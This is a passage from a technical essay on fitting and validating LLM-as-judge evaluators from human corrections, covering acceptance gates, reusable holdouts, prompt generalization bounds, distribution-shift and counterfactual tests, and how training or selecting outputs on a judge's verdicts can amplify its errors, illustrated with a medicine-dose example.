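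SAGE's regression rate was zero in 13 of the 20 combinations, but a gate that accepts no edits would also have a rate of zero, and the paper doesn't report how many edits SAGE accepted. In each of the other seven, SAGE must have accepted at least one edit, because the rate was above zero. The paper also doesn't specify which cases it used to measure the rates. If they were the validation cases that SAGE had used to choose edits, low rates would be partly automatic, because the gate had already rejected edits that broke many of those cases.

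The final scores are better evidence. SAGE scored highest in all 20 combinations and beat SkillOpt by an average of 8.7 points. A version that compared wins and losses case by case but omitted the significance test gained 6.2 of those points. So most of the improvement came from taking losses into account, and the test added about 2.5 points.

Even these scores don't show that SAGE found good edits, because the paper doesn't report a score for the unedited document. If SkillOpt's edits made the document worse, a gate that rejected every edit would also outscore SkillOpt. The SAGE paper also tunes λ, the significance level and the regression limit on held-out data without reporting the chosen values, while SkillOpt's gate has nothing to tune.

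Some of the gains may come from just a few questions. DeepSeek-V4's scores under both gates are multiples of 1/82 on four benchmarks, which suggests that each has 82 test questions. If so, the largest gain, from 34.15% to 48.78% in mathematics, amounts to 12 questions, and the gain on spreadsheets amounts to three.

### Many refits in a row

SAGE acknowledges that its test controls the error for a single comparison, not for a sequence of them. Suppose a team tries 20 candidates that are no better than the current rule, and each has a 5% chance of being accepted. The team will accept one on average, and if the results are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 64%. Reusing the same labelled cases for every decision adds further bias.

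*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this with an average-score gate. Small language models solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their prompts. The gate tested every edit on the same 40 problems, and accepted edits were checked on 120 separate problems to see whether they had helped. When no large improvement was available, the average-score gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed to raise accuracy on the separate problems. Paired tests accepted fewer than one edit per run.

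Many of the useless edits did little harm. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the largest lost nothing, even though none of its accepted edits had helped. A long series of useless edits would still be a nuisance in an evaluator, because each one can change individual verdicts and lengthen the rubric.

PACE also allows a team to check the result after every case, which would invalidate an ordinary McNemar test. It works like a bet in which the candidate starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by half after each win and halves after each loss, and the gate accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. A candidate that is no better than the current rule has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks.

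Eight straight wins bring the stake to 1.5^8 = 25.6, which is enough. Five wins and three losses leave it at 0.95. McNemar's test needs only five straight wins, so being able to stop at any time requires more evidence. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would raise the score by about 18 points. The average-score gate recovered all 18 points but also accepted harmful edits, while PACE recovered 14 and accepted only edits that helped.

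PACE's 5% limit still applies to each candidate separately. A team can make the limit cover a whole series of candidates by making each test stricter. *After the Fix* (2026), another study of agents, applies one such correction, Holm's, to 24 McNemar comparisons. Holm's correction requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/24, or about 0.002, which takes nine wins with no losses in a one-sided test. This works for a fixed list of comparisons, but a team that refits its evaluator every week doesn't know how many there will be.

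ZayxShawn also tried a statistical correction for an ongoing series of tests, but its strictest setting rejected the one edit that really helped. A team could instead refit monthly, combining each month's corrections into one candidate. It would then run 12 tests a year instead of 52, and each candidate would have more mistakes to fix, making a real improvement easier to detect.

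## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled cases

An acceptance gate shows which of two rules did better on a set of labelled replies. The team also needs to know how often the accepted rule will be right on the thousands of replies that nobody labels. The rule's accuracy on the cases used to fit it is a poor guide to this.

LangChain's *Improving LLM-as-judge evaluators using human feedback* describes a tool that makes it easy to measure a judge's accuracy on the same examples used to tune it. An expert labels some examples, and the software reports an "alignment score", the percentage on which the judge and the expert agree. The user then edits the judge's prompt and reruns it on the same examples to raise the score. LangChain suggests starting with at least 20 examples, and in a set of 20, correcting one verdict can raise the score by five percentage points. LangChain also advises adding more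 labelled examples to avoid overfitting, but these stop being a fair test once someone edits the prompt to suit them.

If the team instead draws a held-out set at random from the chatbot's replies, the rule's accuracy on that set will on average equal its accuracy on all such replies.

### Agreement, error rates and chance

Suppose the team holds out 200 replies, and reviewers pass 190 and fail 10. One judge passes all 200. A second judge catches most of the bad replies but also fails some good ones.

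| | Judge that passes everything | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed (of 190) | 190 | 178 |
| Bad replies failed (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

Raw agreement favours the judge that never catches anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own pass rate but gave verdicts at random:

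kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The second judge passes 90% of replies and the reviewers pass 95%. By chance, both would pass a reply 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 86%. Observed agreement is 93%, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86) = 0.50. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero.

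Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the team held out 100 good and 100 bad replies instead, the same second judge's raw agreement would fall to about 87% and its kappa would rise to 0.74. The two error rates don't depend on the mix. The second judge passes 93.7% of good replies and fails 80% of bad ones, and the team can weight these rates by the mix its chatbot actually produces. If 5% of replies are bad, accuracy is 0.95 × 93.7% + 0.05 × 80% = 93%.

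A balanced set also gives a better estimate of the more important rate, the share of bad replies the evaluator catches. Catching 8 of 10 bad replies is consistent with a true rate from 44% to 97%, so a team with only ten bad replies knows very little about how many the evaluator will miss.

### How far a held-out score can be from the truth

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its true value. For a rule written without using the *n* held-out cases:

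chance that the score is off by more than ε ≤ 2 × e^(−2ε²*n*)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2*n*)). With 200 cases, this is √(ln 40 ÷ 400) = 0.096, so the team can be 95% confident that the held-out score is within 9.6 points of the rule's true accuracy. This margin is conservative because the inequality has to hold for any accuracy. For a rule that scores 90%, the usual approximate interval is about 4 points either way.

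If the team tests 20 rules, it has 20 chances to be misled. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) combines this with Hoeffding's inequality by multiplying the right-hand side by the number of rules. For 20 rules, the possible gap for the worst rule becomes √(ln 800 ÷ 400) = 0.129, or 12.9 points.

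This calculation is valid only if the team writes all 20 rules before testing any. In practice, a team tests one refit, learns the result and then writes the next. Suppose it learns only whether the gate accepted each refit. The second refit could be either of two rules, one written after an acceptance and one after a rejection. The third could be any of four, and the twentieth any of 2^19. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^19 = 1,048,575 possible rules. The team will write only 20 of them, but the results on the held-out cases help determine which 20, so the union bound must cover all 1,048,575.

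| What the team does | Rules to cover | Possible gap with 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tests one rule | 1 | 9.6 points |
| Tests 20 rules written in advance | 20 | 12.9 points |
| Tests 20 successive refits and accepts at most 3 | 6,195 | 17.6 points |
| Tests 20 successive refits and accepts any number | 1,048,575 | 20.9 points |
| Tests 20 successive refits and sees each exact score | about 6 × 10^43 | 51.1 points |

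The third row assumes that the team commits in advance to stop after three acceptances. Most possible histories contain more than three acceptances, so ruling them out shrinks the gap.

The team can label far fewer cases if it sees only whether each refit passed, not its score. Testing 20 refits on a fresh set of 200 cases each takes 4,000 labelled cases to keep the gap between measured and true accuracy within 12.9 points. With scores hidden, the team can reuse one set of about 525 cases for all 20 refits and get the same guarantee.

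Even the 20.9-point limit no longer applies once someone reads the held-out errors. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a held-out reply about cough drops, and a team member adds a sentence about cough drops to the rubric. The new rule depends on that reply's content, so it may not be one of the 1,048,575 rules in the count. The team could even write an exception for every held-out error and score 100% without improving on any other reply. People need to read errors to improve a rubric, but those errors should come from a different set of cases.

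### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout that answers many questions about a held-out set while giving away little about its contents. A team would use it like this:

1. The team fits a rule and submits it.
2. The software calculates the rule's accuracy on the fitting cases and on the held-out cases.
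3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the software reports the accuracy on the fitting cases.
4. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out accuracy with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The software also adds noise to the threshold. If a rule scores 91% on the fitting cases and 89% on the held-out ones, the team will probably see 91% and learn only that the two scores are close. If the scores are 97% and 85%, the team will see a number near 85% and know that it has overfitted. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person's record. Here the noise limits what the team can learn about any one held-out case.

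In a simulation, the researchers gave each of 20,000 cases a random label and 10,000 random attributes, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. They used half the cases for fitting and held out the rest. A simulated analyst then chose 500 attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves. The classifier built from these attributes scored over 63% on both halves. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy.

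The guarantee requires far more data than an evaluator team has. Under the paper's theorem, keeping 20 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 million held-out cases, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues note that the values the proof requires aren't meant to be used directly, and they used weaker settings in their own experiment.

Thresholdout also works best when the fitting cases and held-out cases come from the same source. If a team fits its rule to corrections, its scores on the two sets would differ even without overfitting, because corrections are unusually hard cases. Each such difference could use up part of the budget.

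### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt studied competitions on Kaggle, a site where teams submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores on a hidden set of labels. If a new score beats the best previous one by more than a fixed step, their mechanism, the Ladder, reports the new score rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

Suppose the step is 5 points and the best reported score is 80%. A refit that scores 83% is reported as 80%, so the team can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. A refit that scores 87% is reported as 85%. The reported score can rise only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, which limits how much anyone can learn, even from thousands of submissions.

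The proof counts possible histories as the table above does, and the resulting error limit grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But the Ladder was designed for large test sets. With 200 cases and 20 refits, the limit is above 50 points for any choice of step, so the simple accept-or-reject count gives a better guarantee for a short series. Sharing the set among several people also weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

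A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed step. It accepts an improvement larger than *s* ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of cases and *s* is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new submission and the best earlier one. This test is fairly lenient. On 200 cases, a submission with seven wins and three losses would pass, though its *p*-value in a one-sided exact McNemar's test is 0.17.

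Blum and Hardt tested this version with an attack that submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list is slightly better than chance on the hidden labels by luck, so the combined list does much better on those labels but no better than chance on any others. On a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the attack badly inflated scores under Kaggle's usual system but caused only a small bias under the Ladder.

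### Why reused test sets have held up

Real competitors seem to do much less damage than this attack does. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on a larger private set, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

The best-known test of this kind used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs whose test sets researchers had reused for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

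The drop could have three causes. Researchers may have tuned their models to the old test images, the new images may be of a different kind, or the new sample may be harder by chance. Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images the 95% margin of error is at most 1 percentage point.

To separate the other two possible causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models. If tuning to the old images were the cause, later models would have been tuned more, and their gains would shrink on the new images. Instead, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. They also restored the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest new images. They conclude that the new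 images were slightly harder, and that overfitting to the test set is an unlikely explanation.

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why reusing a test set can be harmless. Researchers who use it only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm.

Held-out scores may be less reliable for refitted evaluators than for image classifiers, partly because the held-out sets are much smaller. For a rule that is right 90% of the time, chance moves the score by about 2 points on 200 cases, compared with 0.3 points on 10,000. Refits also tend to produce small gains, so chance can easily determine which one scores highest. And a person can read a held-out reply and add a sentence to the rubric for it in a minute, which is much easier than tuning an image classifier to one photograph.

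The closest evidence on small sets comes from ZayxShawn's experiment, which reused 40 problems to test prompt edits. When no large improvement was available, most of the edits that passed the average-score gate did not help on separate problems. A stricter gate on several hundred cases, with nobody reading the errors, would be much closer to the conditions under which reuse did little harm.

### Whether shorter rubrics overfit less

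The bounds so far depend on how many rules a team might have written. Another approach considers how likely each rule was before anyone looked at the data. There are far more long instructions than short ones, so a search through long instructions is more likely to find one that fits the labelled cases by luck.

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use a language model to measure this. If the language model gives a prompt probability *P*, then with 95% confidence:

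error on new cases − error on fitted cases ≤ √((ln(1 ÷ *P*) + ln(*n* ÷ 0.05) + 2) ÷ (2*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of fitted cases, and no held-out set is needed. Short prompts in ordinary language have a high *P*, so the possible gap is small. The researchers tested this on image classifiers that compare a photograph with a written description of each category. For ImageNet, the formula guaranteed an error rate of at most 32%, within 6 points of the actual test error. Prompts with better guarantees also tended to do better on test images.

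ImageNet has over a million labelled images, but a rubric might be fitted to only 200 cases. We can apply the formula to such a rubric by assuming that each correction adds a 20-token clause and that the language model gives each token a probability of one in ten.

| Clauses in the rubric | Tokens | Possible gap with 200 fitted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 38 points |
| 3 | 60 | 61 points |
| 10 | 200 | over 100 points |

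A gap of over 100 points guarantees nothing. Reducing the ten-clause rubric's gap to 10 points would take about 24,000 cases.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, also find that such bounds are uninformative with fewer than about 1,000 cases. They improve the bounds by first giving the language model a description of the task, so that it assigns a higher probability to sensible prompts. Their test used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments. A search that took the bound into account produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", while a search for accuracy alone produced a long sentence listing race, religion, intent to cause harm and other conditions.

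| Prompt | Error on fitted cases | Error on test cases | Guaranteed maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Long | 8.7% | 14.1% | over 100% |

The long prompt fitted the training cases better but did worse on the test cases, as expected from the argument. But this is only one pair of prompts on one task, and even the better guarantee only limits the error to four times its actual value.

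The argument is more helpful for thinking about individual clauses. A team could use the current rubric as the description given to the language model, so that only the new wording counts against a refit. A general clause such as "the dose must suit the patient's age" would then count against it only a little, while one describing a particular reply in detail would count more. However, the cases counted in *n* would have to be a random sample, and none of them could have been used to write the current rubric. A few new corrections are neither numerous enough nor random, so the formula gives no guarantee for a team that refits from corrections.

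A clause can be short and still be wrong, as with the requirement to mention food, which came from one expert's preferred reply and seems natural but is wrong for many medicines. A long rubric may also need all of its exceptions.

### Held-out results for refined rubrics

Experiments with essay grading show that a rubric can grow and still grade new cases better. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite their own grading rubrics. In each of ten rounds, the model graded ten essays from a fitting set of 100, compared its scores and reasons with the human scores, and proposed a new rubric. The system kept the new rubric only if its scores agreed better with the human scores on 100 separate selection essays. The researchers used the test essays only at the end.

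The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for graded scores. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a score three grades off counts nine times as much as a score one grade off. The table shows results on ASAP, a set of school essays, and TOEFL11, a set of essays by learners of English.

| Starting rubric | ASAP: original | ASAP: refined | TOEFL11: original | TOEFL11: refined |
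|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official scoring guide | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified guide | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence giving the scale | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The single sentence gave the best final rubric on both sets. Refinement made the rubrics longer and more specific by adding explicit conditions of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". This clearly helped on ASAP. On TOEFL11, two refined rubrics did slightly worse than the originals, even though the system kept only changes that improved the selection score. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but they show why the selection score can't serve as the final estimate.

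Refinement beat the official guide for four of five language models on ASAP, but for only two on TOEFL11. The ASAP test had just 179 essays. Harada and colleagues report how much the results varied when a model graded the same essays three times, but this doesn't show how much they would vary with different essays.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* used a similar division for rubrics that predict an expert's comments. After ten rounds of revision, the researchers chose the rubric that did best on the selection documents and scored it on the test documents. They kept all comments on the same document in the same part of the data, so a rubric couldn't score well because other comments on a test document had been used to write it. The dose team should divide its data by conversation for the same reason.

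*Feedback-to-Rubrics* reports that, averaged over nine tasks, the predicted comments scored 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. Having a rubric at all therefore raised scores much more than refining it did. Refinement helped most on a health task, where the score rose from 3.84 to 4.75, but on a materials-science task the score fell from 2.43 to 2.31. On six tasks with a reference rubric, the refined rubrics covered more of the reference criteria on average but also added slightly more criteria that were inappropriate.

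Some of the test sets were very small. The research-proposal task had two documents for selection and three for testing, and the materials-science task had 17 test comments. A language model scored the predictions, and matching an expert's comment is a different task from giving the right verdict. The essay results are therefore more relevant to a pass/fail judge.

Both experiments used a fixed number of labelled cases for each task, so they don't show how accuracy grows as people add labels. A team could measure this by fitting its rule to 25, 50 and then 100 labelled cases and testing each version on the same held-out set. Small gains would be hard to detect. If two versions disagreed on 20 of 200 held-out replies, the better one would have to be right on at least 15 of them, a gain of 5 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant under McNemar's test.

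## Testing a fitted rule on cases unlike those it was fitted to

A random held-out set estimates accuracy on replies like those the team has already labelled. If none of the labelled replies is about eye drops, the held-out set won't show that the rule misjudges replies about them.

### Holding out topics, periods and sources

Suppose the dose team labels 200 replies, ten for each of 20 common medicines, and fits its rule to a random half. Nearly every held-out reply is then about a medicine that also appears in the fitting cases, and many give the same dose in almost the same words. A judge that keeps the fitting cases as examples can often copy the verdict from a similar one.

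Suppose the rule is right on 96% of replies about medicines in the fitting cases and 80% of replies about other medicines. The random split gives a score of about 96%. If the team fits the rule to ten medicines and tests it on the other ten, the score is about 80%. The rule's accuracy on the chatbot's real traffic is probably between the two. If half of the chatbot's replies concern medicines outside the labelled 20, it is 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 80% = 88%. The team can count the replies about other medicines without labelling them.

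The team can also split the data by time, fitting the rule to replies from before a certain date and testing it on later ones, as with VERA's later test set. Reviewers' standards may also have changed by then, so the reviewers should relabel some earlier replies before anyone blames the rule for a lower score. To split by source, the team holds out every reply from one chatbot model, which helps predict how well the rule will work when the company changes models.

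The team should choose the rule's settings without using the held-out group either. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, fits a small judge to 350 questions from one domain, chooses its settings on 50 more from the same domain, and tests it on 100 questions from another.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much near-copies can inflate a score. They trained judges to choose which of two answers to a difficult mathematics problem was correct, then tested them on new answers to both training problems and unseen problems. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders. The table shows results for the largest judge, Mistral-24B, after training on pairs of good and bad verdicts.

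| | Problems from training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| After training | 79.1% | 69.7% |

The untrained judge did equally well on both groups, so the new problems weren't harder. The 9.4-point gap must come from training on the same problems, probably because the judge had learned some of their solutions. Splitting the answers at random, with the same problems on both sides, would have hidden this gap. About three-quarters of the improvement carried over to new problems. On a broader set of knowledge questions, the gap after training was only 3.4 points.

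The researchers also trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. All of these scores are for new problems.

| Judge | Untrained, older answers | Untrained, newer answers | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
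| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

The judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, but so did the untrained judges. The newer answers were simply harder to judge, so a drop in score doesn't prove that a judge depends too much on its training cases. The last two columns are a better comparison because they use the same test. Training on newer answers raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points. (The paper's text gives 7.6 points for Mistral-24B, but its published scores give 4.4.)

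Those judges were trained from scratch, whereas a refit usually starts from the judge already in use. When Singh and colleagues gave the older judges extra training on newer answers, accuracy on newer answers rose 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and did not change for Ministral. Accuracy on older answers rose slightly for Llama and fell 1 to 2 points for the other two. The extra training was about a third as long as training from scratch, so a longer refit might have gained more.

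### Changing one fact at a time

A team can also test whether a verdict depends on the right facts by changing one thing in a case with a known verdict. Some changes should leave the verdict unchanged and others should reverse it, as in the boundary pairs of the regression set.

Researchers tested language software this way before LLM judges were common. Contrast sets, a method from 2020, change test cases slightly, usually in ways that change the right answer. CheckList, from the same year, includes edits that should leave the answer unchanged and edits that should move it in a known direction.

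Suppose an adult with a headache asks about a painkiller, and the chatbot quotes the adult dose on the label. The right verdict is a pass. The table shows how three versions of the dose rule handle four altered cases.

| Change | Right verdict | Fail every dose | Pass every label dose | Pass label doses, but not for small children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the reply and keep the dose | pass | fail | pass | pass |
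| Change the headache to a toothache | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Change the adult to a small child | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Double the dose, to one on no label | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The rule that fails every dose never changes its verdict, so it would look stable if the team tested it only on reworded cases. The rule that passes every label dose wrongly keeps its verdict when the patient changes from an adult to a child.

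The rule with an exception for small children gets all four cases right, which shows that it responds to the patient's age and the size of the dose in this conversation. But it would wrongly fail a reply that gives a small child the correct children's dose, as the ripple-down exception did, and the team would need a fifth case to find this mistake. Altered cases test only the distinctions that someone thought of, and like other hand-picked cases, they can't show how accurate the rule is on real replies.

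The edits need care because a judge may react to an accidental difference. If the version about a child is also longer, a changed verdict might be due to its length. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a model edits scientific sentences to claim more than their evidence supports. It must make exactly one edit, keep every fact and number, and preserve the style and approximate length. The dose team can change "I" to "my two-year-old" in the user's question and leave the chatbot's reply unchanged.

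When a model writes the altered cases, people should check them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research organisation RAND that generates such tests. In one experiment, the software altered 16 records of an AI agent at work so that each would violate a rubric, and reviewers had to correct 14 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged 11 of the 16 correctly, while three other judges got 14 right. On records altered to satisfy the rubric, Opus was right on 15 of 16 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12. Opus seemed too lenient and Gemini too strict, but 16 cases are too few to be sure.

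Larger tests suggest that small judges often fail to reverse their verdicts when they should. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a model wrote two responses to each of about 500 health conversations, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. A 7-billion-parameter judge reversed its verdict as expected on only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, and a stronger judge would probably do better.

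Stability under rewording is much weaker evidence of a good judge. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked judges to find the step where a chain of reasoning went wrong. When another model paraphrased the faulty step in 285 records, GPT-4.1 went from 174 correct answers to 178, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 167 to 168. Their accuracy hardly changed, but both were wrong about 40% of the time with either wording.

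A changed verdict may also be random variation, so the team should rerun the original case as well. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares each judge's agreement with itself across different wordings of a request with its agreement across identical repeats. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell by 0.181 on a task with ordered scores and by 0.057 on the next most affected task.

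### Using a rubric with other judges and on other benchmarks

Some rubrics keep working when the judge changes. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gave five judges a set of criteria fitted with one judge. They averaged 80.6% accuracy on RubricBench, a test of choosing between two responses, compared with 57.4% without the criteria. Only the judge changed, so the result doesn't show how the criteria would work in another domain. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that a revised rubric can keep its benchmark score while changing the judge's preferences in another domain.

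Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, avoid carrying a fixed rubric over by building a new one for every question. Their method, recursive rubric refinement, works like this:

1. A language model reads the question and eight sample responses, then writes criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower criteria to replace it.
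3. The system discards proposals that overlap with existing criteria or favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's.
4. It repeats the splitting and filtering until it has rejected too many proposals, then adjusts the weights so that criteria that tend to agree don't count several times over.

With GPT-4o as the judge, refinement raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs of responses, and from 67.1% to 73.7% on a large set of human preferences. Criteria that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone lowered its JudgeBench accuracy to 42.9%.

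Refinement reached 73.3% on JudgeBench with sample responses from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. A rubric written from one system's outputs can evidently miss distinctions that a second system's outputs would reveal. When the dose team drafts new conditions, it could read replies from several chatbots and not just its own.

### When verdicts train or select outputs

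So far the evaluator has only measured the chatbot. If the company also uses the evaluator's verdicts to train it, the chatbot's replies move towards whatever the evaluator passes.

Suppose parents ask about doses for small children. At first, 95% of the chatbot's replies give the correct children's dose and 5% give the adult dose. The evaluator passes every adult dose, because it appears on a label. It wrongly fails 10% of the correct replies, perhaps because it misreads the table of children's doses. In each round, the company keeps the replies that passed and trains the chatbot to produce the same mix. The ratio of adult doses to correct ones then grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.9 per round:

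| Rounds of training | Replies giving the adult dose | Replies the evaluator passes | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 13% | 91% | 78% |
| 20 | 30% | 93% | 63% |
| 30 | 55% | 95.5% | 40% |

The rule never changed, but its accuracy fell by more than half while the pass rate rose. It would still score 85.5% on a held-out set from before the training. Real training is less mechanical than this, and a company would probably notice the unsafe replies before round 30.

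Shen and colleagues warn that training can amplify even small scoring biases. They used their refined rubrics to train two small models on 4,000 everyday prompts, then tested the models on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 37.1% |
| Trained with a judge and no rubrics | 57.0% | 44.1% |
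| Trained with unrefined rubrics | 59.3% | 47.2% |
| Trained with refined rubrics | 61.7% | 49.3% |

The benefits of training therefore carried over to medicine, but training with unrefined rubrics already gave most of the gain. Refining the rubrics added 2.4 and 2.1 points. The difference looked much larger during training, when Qwen's score rose by about 150% under the refined rubrics and by 10% to 20% under the unrefined ones. These percentages aren't strictly comparable because different rubrics have different scales, but a large rise in the training score was a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

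A more accurate judge also may not always be more useful for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using judges that gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Ratings produced better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings the researchers checked.

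Ties are a likely explanation. The training method compares eight responses to the same question and learns from differences in their scores. If two responses both meet a criterion, a true/false verdict scores them equally, while ratings of 7 and 9 give the method a difference to learn from, even if neither rating is quite right.

The evidence for this mismatch is limited. If ratings made no difference, they would still win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons about 23% of the time. Other changes to the judge affected its accuracy and its usefulness for training in the same direction. For example, asking it to assess all criteria in one call lowered its accuracy in seven of eight settings, and training with it then produced the better model in only six of 16 comparisons. Language models also supplied both the reference labels and the final grades, so the experiment doesn't show which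 models people would prefer.

A company can also use a judge to select replies without any training. Zhang and colleagues had models write several responses to each question and used the judge to pick one. The final grade was on average 7.8 points higher with four responses than with one, and 17.2 points higher with 40. The final grader was a stronger model, but it also used rubrics. If a rubric omits the patient's age, the judge can pick a reply that recommends an adult dose for a child, and the grader can approve it.

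People therefore need to label new replies after each stretch of training and each change to the selection process. In the example of children's doses, about 14% of the replies that pass after ten rounds give the adult dose. If a pharmacist read 50 of these replies, chosen at random, the chance of finding no adult doses would be less than one in 2,000.
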